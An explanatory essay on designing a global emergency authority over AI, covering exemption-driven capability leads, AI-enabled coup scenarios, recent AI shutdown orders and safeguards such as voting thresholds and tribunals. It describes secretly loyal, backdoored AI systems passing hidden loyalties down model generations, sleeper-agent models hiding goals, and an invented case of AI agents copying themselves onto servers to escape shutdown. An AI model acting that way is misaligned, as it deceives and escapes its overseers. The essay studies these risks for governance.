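Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need to do them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the figure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

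Suppose an authority halts AI development for 12 months but exempts one developer. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, the exempt developer gains three doublings, an eightfold increase. If, when the halt began, every leading company's best system could handle tasks that take a skilled person two working days, the exempt developer's system could handle sixteen-day tasks by the end, while the others would still be limited to two-day tasks. In general, after a halt of *T* months with a doubling time of *d* months, the exempt developer's system can handle tasks 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> times as long as its competitors' systems can.

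The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it is sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling every three months would give a sixteenfold lead, but doubling every six months would give only a fourfold lead.

It also assumes that the exempt developer can keep up the pace alone. The trend comes from many companies that compete, borrow one another's ideas and raise money by selling products, so a single company might slow down. It might also speed up if its systems did more of the research.

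The estimate also assumes that other developers make no progress, but their researchers could keep thinking and running small experiments. If they progressed at half the usual speed, they would gain one and a half doublings, and the exempt developer's lead would shrink to a factor of about 2.8. A further assumption is that the exempt developer starts level with the leaders. If it began a year behind, it would only catch up.

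If a company's AI could do tasks eight times as long as its rivals' AI could, that lead would matter most if it let the company do something that nobody else could do or defend against, such as breaking into well-protected networks without human help. The lead would not make the company eight times as powerful, and nobody can say in advance whether such a capability would appear at task lengths of three days, sixteen days or a hundred.

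The exempted developer's lead would also outlast the exemption. When a parliament cancels an emergency decree, the ruler loses the power it gave him, although some of the harm, such as deaths in custody, is permanent. An authority could withdraw an exemption just as easily, but the developer would keep the model, the data and everything its staff had learned. If all the companies then resumed at the same speed, each doubling its task length every four months, the developer's lead would stay at eight to one.

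Other companies could narrow the exempt developer's lead by hiring its staff or copying its methods. The authority could try to eliminate the lead by ordering the developer to delete its new model, but somebody could copy the model's files beforehand. Forcing the developer to share the model would spread the capabilities that the halt was meant to prevent. Renewing the halt for a second year with the same exemption would raise the lead to 64 to one, so the exempt developer would have a strong reason to support renewal.

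### Control by a few people

A large lead would be less dangerous if its holder still depended on many other people, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that dependence. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at work that matters for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It argues that company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such systems for a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

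Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In South Korea in December 2024, the soldiers' hesitation helped the National Assembly end martial law. Drones and robots that obeyed only the president would carry out his orders without hesitation. AI systems that did the work of civil servants could also run censorship and surveillance for him, and strikes would lose much of their force if machines could replace the strikers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such a regime might also last longer, because the permanent loyalty of AI supporters is much easier to ensure than that of human ones.

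AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a chief executive replaces most of his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, and each generation then builds it into the next, until secretly loyal systems are working inside the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations.

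The danger grows if only a few people can use the best AI systems. They might design weapons without engineers who could warn the public, or search a constitution for loopholes faster than its defenders could close them. They might need to control only part of an army to seize power, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with systems that companies use internally, describes how a government could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it, by coming to rely on advanced AI for its most important operations.

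Davidson and colleagues illustrate their argument with a fictional scenario set in 2030, in which the US government puts all advanced AI work under one director in the name of national security. He replaces his staff with AI systems loyal to him, and these systems plant hidden loyalties in the military's machines. Eventually, combat robots surround the White House. The same starting conditions would exist if a global halt exempted one project, or if an authority ran its own project while everyone else had to stop.

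Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the evidence for most of these steps is reasoning about what future systems could do. The argument about dependence is the most convincing because it is based on how rulers have lost power in the past. The argument about secret loyalties requires more to go right, because the plotter would have to hide the instruction from every colleague, auditor and rival system across several generations of models.

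Davidson and colleagues posted a summary of the research on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI, and readers responded. One warned that leaders who took the risk of a coup seriously might install allies to supervise AI companies and act against people they disliked. Preventing a coup would likewise give an emergency authority a good pretext for declaring an emergency. Another feared a takeover by hackers as much as one by leaders, because limiting control of an AI system to a few trusted people does little good if an outsider can impersonate one of them.

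The sharpest exchange was over whether rule by a few people might be the lesser evil. According to the summary, preventing coups would be worth the effort even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader replied that in that case a human takeover might be desirable. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover 10 per cent of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent, the expected loss without a coup is 20 per cent. A coup that ended the race to build AI, and with it the risk of an AI takeover, would cut the loss to 10 per cent.

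Another contributor answered that a coup would reduce the danger of an AI takeover less than the calculation implied. Someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power, and most of the people who could have checked the AI would be his opponents. If the AI then handed power back to him, it was probably safe all along, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over. This is a good answer, but anybody who thinks an AI takeover very likely may still prefer an overbearing authority to none. Much of the disagreement about emergency powers over AI depends on that probability, which nobody can reliably estimate.

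### What happens without an authority

A few people already make emergency decisions about AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. The models had been on the market for three days, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

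Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the order. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

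One department of one government thus cut users worldwide off from an AI product for more than two weeks, based on evidence it did not publish. The administration had also long been in dispute with Anthropic because it wanted broader military access to the company's models than Anthropic's rules allowed. No public evidence proves that the order was a pretext. But a customer in Kenya, for example, had no vote in the decision and no practical way to contest it.

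Companies have made similar decisions for themselves. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. OpenAI chose what to stop and when, and complained that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom, it made the choice without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Outsiders had little ability to verify either company's account.

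Voluntary pauses also exempt every company that does not pause. If a company stopped all progress for six weeks, its competitors would gain about 27 per cent on it, assuming a four-month doubling time. That lead is small compared with the eightfold one, but it would go to the least cautious company, and that prospect may discourage the next pause.

California officials want emergency powers over AI as well. On 16 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published a report proposing that state officials be able to halt a model at once if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with a court reviewing the order afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature has not approved the idea. If it does, a state government could switch off models that people use around the world, since OpenAI and Anthropic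 both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

The strongest argument for a global authority is therefore that emergencies concentrate power even without one. Chatham House researchers found that in past crises power tended to gather temporarily in a few hands, and that crises mostly strengthened existing institutions. Without an international body, an AI disaster would probably strengthen the White House, the Chinese leadership and a few company boards. A global authority that had to persuade many governments and give reasons would spread the decision more widely. One of the LessWrong readers made a similar point about control of the AI itself, saying he could accept only UN control because if a company or country controls the AI, everyone outside it has no say.

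This argument is right that power is already concentrated without an authority. But creating one would leave the Commerce Department with its export controls and companies free to pause on their own terms. The authority would be another holder of emergency power, and it would reduce the existing concentration only if its decisions limited what Washington, Beijing and the companies could do. Those governments show little sign of accepting such limits.

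Scattered decisions also leave people with alternatives. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could turn to a competitor, whereas a global halt would apply to every company at once. In its November proposal, OpenAI said that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, and in the same proposal it asks for common standards because competition penalises caution. Still, a mistaken or dishonest order would do less damage if it reached only one company.

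Some emergencies can be handled without an emergency authority. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Companies and government security experts shared information informally, and by that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering an internet domain name. Chatham House researchers say this worked partly because the crisis was limited enough for experts to handle without political negotiation. But WannaCry had an unusually simple fix, and there might not be one for AI agents that could change their methods.

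## Which safeguards could keep an AI emergency authority in check?

If AI agents spread across several countries and kept changing their methods, no single government could order all of them shut down. An authority with that power would need limits on when it may act, what it may order and how long its orders last. Many such limits have been tested in national constitutions and the two human rights treaties, but they were designed for governments, not for a body that commands governments.

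### Where the treaty model does not fit

The emergency clauses of the two treaties govern states that suspend their own duties, whereas an AI emergency authority would give orders to others. Some of the treaty rules would still suit it. The authority could be required to show a grave and imminent threat, go no further than the threat strictly requires, and stop when the threat has passed.

Other parts would have to change. The authority's founding treaty would need to bind the authority itself to respect human rights, and to let national courts review how their own governments carry out its orders. Otherwise a government could claim it had no choice, as Switzerland did over the UN blacklist. A derogating state notifies the other treaty parties, but the authority would have to notify the public and the companies and governments that must obey its orders.

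The margin of appreciation should not apply to a global authority at all. Such an authority would be neither responsible for the life of one nation nor in direct contact with events, so judges would have less reason to defer to it.

The treaties also protect individuals, whereas an unfair AI halt might mainly harm a rival company or a whole country. No list of non-derogable rights covers such harm, so a rule against favouritism would need another source.

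### Deciding that there is an emergency

A defined threshold makes it harder to invent or exaggerate an emergency, because critics can compare the claim with the definition. It fails if officials can change the definition when they need to, as the WHO did in May 2009 when it dropped severity from its description of a pandemic. Numerical thresholds also go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for training runs above a set amount of computation, and estimates that the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one draft treaty would have governments review its limit at least once a year, while two other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Either schedule could work if no revision applied to an incident already under discussion.

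A loose definition of an AI emergency would allow one to be declared every day. The World Internet Conference report puts the number of documented AI incidents worldwide at about 400 in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. But if the definition required mass casualties, the authority would act too late on some of the events that worry researchers most. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists warning signs such as a small disaster, an AI system slowly acquiring resources, and an AI system trying and failing to do something its makers did not want.

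A reasonable compromise would be to let the authority act only when a danger to many lives or essential services in more than one country is actual or imminent, and the developer and the governments concerned cannot or will not stop it by ordinary means. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met this test, because OpenAI was already containing its agents by the time anyone identified them. The words "will not" would let the authority act when a government was shielding one of its own companies.

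Published reasons let outsiders check whether the threshold has been met, but they are easy to fake. Many derogation notices during the pandemic contained almost no information, and a bare duty to give reasons would probably produce more notices like them. The founding treaty could instead make a declaration invalid unless it named the AI system, summarised the evidence and the main doubts about it, and recorded how each member voted and why the minority disagreed. The WHO published both sides of the argument over mpox in 2022 and was still able to act.

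A declaration of an AI emergency should also have to state what would end it, since no obvious measure would show that the danger had passed. For example, the emergency might end once inspectors had gone seven days without finding a copy of the model running outside its developer's computers. If members could not agree on an end point, they would have good reason to keep the first period very short.

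The authority would also need early information from companies, which may fear that a report will be used against them. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's code for AI companies, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A record of near misses would help an authority set a sensible threshold and let critics see whether it treated similar incidents alike.

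### Keeping those who benefit away from the decision

Nobody who gains from an emergency should be able to declare one. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to respond to it, which could leave the declaration to a committee of member states. The WHO has never tried this, and the nearest evidence is the Roman dictatorship, whose rules lasted only as long as ambitious generals respected them.

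For AI, the separation would also have to cover companies and governments. Voting members could be barred from owning shares in AI developers or having recently worked for one. Experts with such ties, who would include many of the best, could give evidence but not vote. The authority's budget should stay the same during an emergency, so that its staff gain nothing from one.

Members should also recuse themselves when their own country's companies are involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, and the Convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters vote, in which neither state takes part. The rule is well designed but untested, since no state demanded such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The UN Charter also requires parties to a dispute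 to abstain from some Security Council votes, but members have mostly ignored this. Recusal therefore needs an outsider to enforce it, such as a court registrar.

Some treaty proposals would break this rule from the start. According to Scholefield and colleagues, several would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above a certain size. If the authority ran that laboratory, every halt it ordered would extend its own lead.

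### Limiting what it may order

A closed list of permitted measures stops an authority from using a real emergency for unrelated purposes. The UN Charter has no such list for the Security Council's non-military measures, which Article 41 says "may include" various sanctions. In 1993 the Council used its Chapter VII powers to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. Two years later the court's own appeal judges upheld its creation, partly because Article 41 gave only examples. The court did valuable work, but few of the states that signed the Charter in 1945 can have expected the Council to create one.

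The emergency measures in the World Internet Conference's proposal are broad enough to grow in the same way. A closed list for AI could be much shorter. The authority might be able to order companies to preserve records, admit inspectors, disconnect a named model, stop training it, and stop renting computers to whoever was running it. It could not take possession of a model, freeze a person's assets or cut off a network. Its members would have to amend the treaty to give it any other power.

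A closed list does not enforce itself, as President Yoon's ban on the National Assembly and Donald Trump's emergency tariffs both showed.

Some matters should be off limits even to a listed measure, including elections, the sittings of parliaments and courts, and the work of journalists. The list of protected matters should also cover people who are campaigning, which the American Convention's list does not. An AI authority would seldom have reason to postpone an election, but it might well be asked to shut down the chatbots, translation tools and messaging services that an opposition party relied on. Governments have already taken cruder measures, as Uganda's did when it cut off the internet on the eve of its January 2021 election.

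The treaty could bar the authority from restricting campaigning, or any communication service in general use, in a country within 90 days of a national vote. A drawback is that someone who knew about the rule might release a dangerous system during an election. Allowing the authority to disconnect one named model, for every user and party alike, would deal with most of that risk.

A further clause would protect people from their own governments by stating that a declaration by the authority is not evidence of a public emergency under the ICCPR or the ECHR. A president who wanted to search an opposition party's servers could not then simply cite the global declaration, and would still have to prove a threat to the life of the nation.

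### Applying the rules to everyone

Applying emergency restrictions equally to all developers is the most important safeguard for the balance of power, because a single exempt developer could gain an eightfold lead in a year. It is also the hardest to keep, since some exemptions make sense.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allowed exceptions to its bans only when the member states together approved them for a particular use and period. Asthma inhalers kept using ozone-depleting gases until manufacturers had a substitute. The pesticide methyl bromide was harder to phase out. In 2005, the first year of the ban in richer countries, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use, mostly for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries, and it kept requesting them for about another decade. Publicity and annual votes reduced special treatment but did not prevent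 it.

An AI authority could follow the same approach with one stricter rule. An exemption could let researchers study an existing model or use it to defend networks, but never train a more capable one. Every laboratory that met the same published conditions could receive an exemption. This would preserve most of the benefit of defensive research and remove most of the lead that exempt laboratories could gain over others.

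The rule would have to cover governments. The AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026 left out military AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. An authority that also left it out would stop civilian companies while armies continued their AI work. That might be worse than no halt, because armies are better placed than companies to seize power.

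### Ending the emergency and answering for it

Under a supermajority escalator, each extension of an emergency would need a larger majority than the last, or the emergency would end. An AI authority's orders would have to lapse automatically on the expiry date, because a limit that depends on officials choosing to stop is weak, as the WHO's polio recommendations showed. A new declaration on the same facts should also need the larger majority, or the authority could let an emergency lapse and declare it again days later.

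Independent review blocks orders that have no basis or reach too far, and its value depends on the remedy the reviewer can give. A court could annul the freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets, but Haiti's cholera victims had no such recourse. UN peacekeepers brought the disease there in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and American judges ruled in 2015 and 2016 that it was immune from lawsuits.

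An AI authority would need its own tribunal, with judges it could not appoint or remove. The tribunal should be able to suspend or annul an order within days and award compensation from a fund member states had already paid into. Users as well as companies should be able to bring cases, because a hospital whose diagnostic software stopped working may have more at stake than the developer, which might welcome an order that also stopped its rivals. Before accepting an international organisation's immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether people had a reasonable alternative way to complain. The treaty could go further and remove the authority's immunity in national courts whenever its tribunal failed to rule in time.

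A compulsory inquiry after an emergency deals with exaggeration that nobody could prove at the time and with powers that officials quietly keep. Canada's Emergencies Act requires the government to open one within 60 days of an emergency's end. After the Ottawa protests of 2022, the inquiry obtained confidential cabinet documents and questioned Justin Trudeau in public. The judge who led it, Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though he said he reached that view reluctantly. A year later, a Federal Court judge ruled that it had not. An inquiry is therefore no substitute for a court, but this one made public much of the evidence that people needed to judge for themselves.

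The authority should not choose its own investigators, as the WHO's Director-General does by appointing the members of its review committee. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's scientific panel on AI or a network of national safety institutes could audit the response to a crisis. One advantage of the UN panel is that it would have no emergency powers of its own to defend, since the General Assembly established it in August 2025 to assess evidence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

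An inquiry should also follow when the authority considers declaring an emergency but does not. Of these safeguards, only this one would catch a powerful state blocking a declaration. A third of the members could be enough to open such an inquiry.

### How many votes should a declaration need?

The number of votes required decides which mistakes the authority makes. Suppose 15 members vote on whether there is an emergency. When there is none, each votes yes with a chance of 0.3, and when there is one, with a chance of 0.8. Nobody knows the real figures, so these only show how the rule behaves. If the members vote independently, the chance of exactly *i* yes votes is

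C(15, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>15 − *i*</sup>

where *p* is each member's chance of voting yes and C(15, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* members out of 15. Adding up the results from eight to 15 gives the chance that a motion needing eight votes will pass.

| | 8 votes: false emergency declared | 8 votes: real emergency declared | 10 votes: false emergency declared | 10 votes: real emergency declared |
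|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 vote independently | 5.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| Five always vote yes | 61.7% | over 99.9% | 15.0% | 99.4% |
| Five always vote no | 0.2% | 67.8% | under 0.1% | 10.7% |

If members vote independently, requiring ten votes instead of eight cuts false declarations from one in 20 to about one in 270. It also increases the share of real emergencies the authority misses from 0.4 per cent to about 6 per cent.

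Which rule is better depends partly on how rare real emergencies are. If only one in 20 alarms that reached the members was real, almost half of all declarations under the eight-vote rule would be false, because false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Under the ten-vote rule, about 7 per cent would be false. Missing a real emergency could be much worse than declaring a false one, but members could vote again when more evidence arrived, whereas a false halt might do its damage within weeks.

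The authority should reopen a failed motion only on new evidence. If members voted on the same false alarm every day for a month, judging it afresh each time, a motion needing ten votes would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once, and a motion needing eight would have about a 79 per cent chance.

The second and third rows of the table are more worrying. Five members who always vote yes might represent governments that depend on a dominant state, and five who always vote no might be protecting that state's companies. Requiring ten votes protects well against the first group but gives the second something close to a veto, since only one real emergency in nine would be declared. No voting rule solves both problems, so the authority would have to prevent blocs from forming. If a cap on seats kept any bloc to two members, a bloc that always voted yes would raise false declarations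 under the ten-vote rule to only 1.8 per cent, and with a bloc that always voted no, 74.7 per cent of real emergencies would still be declared. Such a cap is easy to write for formal alliances but much harder to write for states that vote together under informal pressure.

By the same arithmetic, if a real emergency continued but the evidence stayed as it was, a renewal needing 12 of the 15 votes would pass only 65 per cent of the time. If better evidence had raised each member's chance of voting yes from 0.8 to 0.95, it would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger majority at each renewal thus gives the authority a reason to keep investigating, and makes the emergency more likely to end if the authority learns nothing new.

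All these figures overstate the protection if the members share information. Suppose all 15 rely on one briefing, which is misleading in one false alarm out of five. When it is misleading, each member votes yes with a chance of 0.8, as if the emergency were real, and otherwise with a chance of 0.175. Each member still votes yes in 30 per cent of false alarms, but the members now tend to make mistakes together. A false emergency passes about 20 per cent of the time with eight votes needed and about 19 per cent with ten, so requiring the larger majority barely helps.

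An AI authority would be especially vulnerable to false briefings, because its members would often depend on the records of a single developer. Heath's proposal that experts write down their views before they meet would reduce the pressure to agree, but it would not correct a false briefing that all of them had read. The better remedy is to have two teams of inspectors from different institutes examine the evidence separately, and to give the members both reports.

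### An invented incident

The following example is invented. On the morning of 3 May, electricity companies in two countries find the same intruders in their control systems. A developer in a third country recognises them as AI agents from one of its tests. The agents have copied themselves onto rented servers, and the developer cannot shut them down. The emergency authority has 15 voting members, a separate panel of seven that chooses measures, and a tribunal.

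| When | Step | Vote | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 (09:00, 3 May) | Developer reports the incident | None | No expiry |
| Hour 2 | Authority publishes a warning, asks for records | None needed, since nobody has to obey | No expiry |
| Hour 11 | Two inspection teams report separately | None | No expiry |
| Hour 14 (23:00, 3 May) | Members declare an emergency | 11 to 4; 10 needed | 23:00, 17 May |
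| Hour 16 (01:00, 4 May) | Panel orders all server companies to disconnect the model and keep records | 6 to 1; 4 needed | 01:00, 6 May, unless a judge confirms it |
| Hour 60 (21:00, 5 May) | Judge confirms the order with one change | One judge | With the declaration |
| 17 May | Members renew for 30 days | 12 to 3; 11 needed | 23:00, 16 June |
| 16 June | Second renewal fails | 8 to 7; 12 needed | Emergency ends at 23:00 |
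| 30 June | Inquiry opens | None, since it is compulsory | Report due 30 December |

The member from the developer's country steps aside before the first vote, and a reserve from a country with no large AI company takes the seat. Without reserves, only 14 people would vote, and a real emergency would be harder to declare.

The panel of seven receives three requests on the first night. A rival company proposes stopping all large training runs worldwide, and the panel refuses because the evidence concerns one model. A defence ministry asks to keep training its own copy of that model. The panel refuses, but allows any accredited laboratory, including the ministry's, to study the existing copy in isolation. One of the affected governments, which faces an election on 23 May, asks the panel to suspend messaging services. The panel has no power to do so, and the government can act only under its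 own law and treaty duties.

The judge's change on 5 May lets a hospital network keep using an older version of the model to read scans on computers with no outside connection. Later a server company shows that the authority listed it by mistake, and the tribunal awards the company its lost income.

By 16 June, inspectors have found no running copy for three weeks, longer than the declaration required for the emergency to end. Eight members still want to continue it in case the agents return, a reason that a government can always give. Under a simple majority rule, the emergency would go on.

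The illustration favors the authority in one respect, because its timeline starts when the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI did not know what had happened in the July 2026 attack until a week after it ended.

### Would the safeguards cost too much time?

An attack can spread across the world in an hour, and Wilkinson and colleagues think that consensus-based international talks are too slow for an AI crisis. In the invented incident, 16 hours pass between the report and the first order. Most of that time goes to finding out what happened, which a careful authority would have to do anyway. The judge, the expiry dates and the inquiry all come after the order, so they do not delay it.

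Rehearsal would shorten the remaining delay. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments write emergency plans and test them. Drafting the possible orders in advance would also help, and a closed list makes that easier. Legislators can act quickly when the rule is clear, as South Korea's National Assembly did when it voted down martial law within about three hours of its declaration.

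For faster dangers, the chief inspector could have the power to disconnect one named model for 24 hours. The order would lapse unless the members declared an emergency, and the inspector could not repeat it on the same facts. A mistaken order would cost a company a day's business, which is reasonable.

Some attacks would still be over in minutes, too fast for any international body to stop, with or without safeguards. The only useful defences would be those already built into the systems. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers install "kill switches", which shut down or pause a system, and circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous. Developers can use these without permission, since the safeguards restrict only the authority's power to compel.

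### Does secret evidence defeat review?

Some AI evidence would be dangerous to publish, but judges cannot test evidence that nobody may discuss. National courts have handled this problem with special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They see the secret material and argue for the person affected, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. Britain used them in the detention cases that led to *A. and Others*. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could help, but not when the public part of the case was so vague that the person could not give them useful instructions.

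AI evidence is easier to handle in one way, because the company that an order stops usually produced the evidence and there is little reason to hide it from that company. It would be withheld from the company's competitors, its customers and the public. They could be given a summary detailed enough for them to respond to, and an order based only on undisclosed evidence could be set to expire after two weeks.

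Many AI secrets also need protection for only a short time. Revealing a flaw in a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes it, but does little or no harm afterwards. The authority could be required to publish its evidence within, say, six months, except for material such as weapon designs, with a judge deciding on each exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a state cover equipment or restrict entry to some rooms during an inspection, as long as it satisfies the inspectors in another way.

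It is a bigger problem if a company withholds or alters evidence, because neither the authority nor the tribunal would know. The treaty in Miotti's paper would protect whistleblowers, which matters because a company's employees may be the only people able to say that its records are incomplete. But the protection helps only if someone is willing to speak, and a company that had replaced most of its staff with AI systems would have few people who could.

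### Would the great powers ignore it?

The United States and China would probably resist outside control of AI, at least at first. The Bridgetown summit ended with Guterres asking governments to agree a framework for AI risks within a year, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and sees no benefit in letting others do so, while China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models.

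Safeguards cannot force either country to join, but a closed list and automatic expiry might make joining less unattractive by limiting what a government would be agreeing to. Both countries would almost certainly still demand a veto. A veto would protect them from a dishonest declaration, but it would also stop the authority from acting against the companies most likely to cause an emergency. The Security Council already has this weakness.

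Smaller countries have some power over what they buy. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that her government should be able to switch off any AI system it has purchased, as a condition of the sale. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. A group of countries that bought AI together could enforce both conditions. But they would control only the use of AI within their borders, and a company could keep developing a dangerous model elsewhere.

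The authority's powers should depend on who has joined. While the United States and China stay out, it could issue warnings, investigate incidents, and order the disconnection of named models in its member countries. It should not be able to halt development, because a halt would in effect exempt the countries that had refused the rules. It could gain that power only once the treaty covered nearly all of the world's largest training runs.
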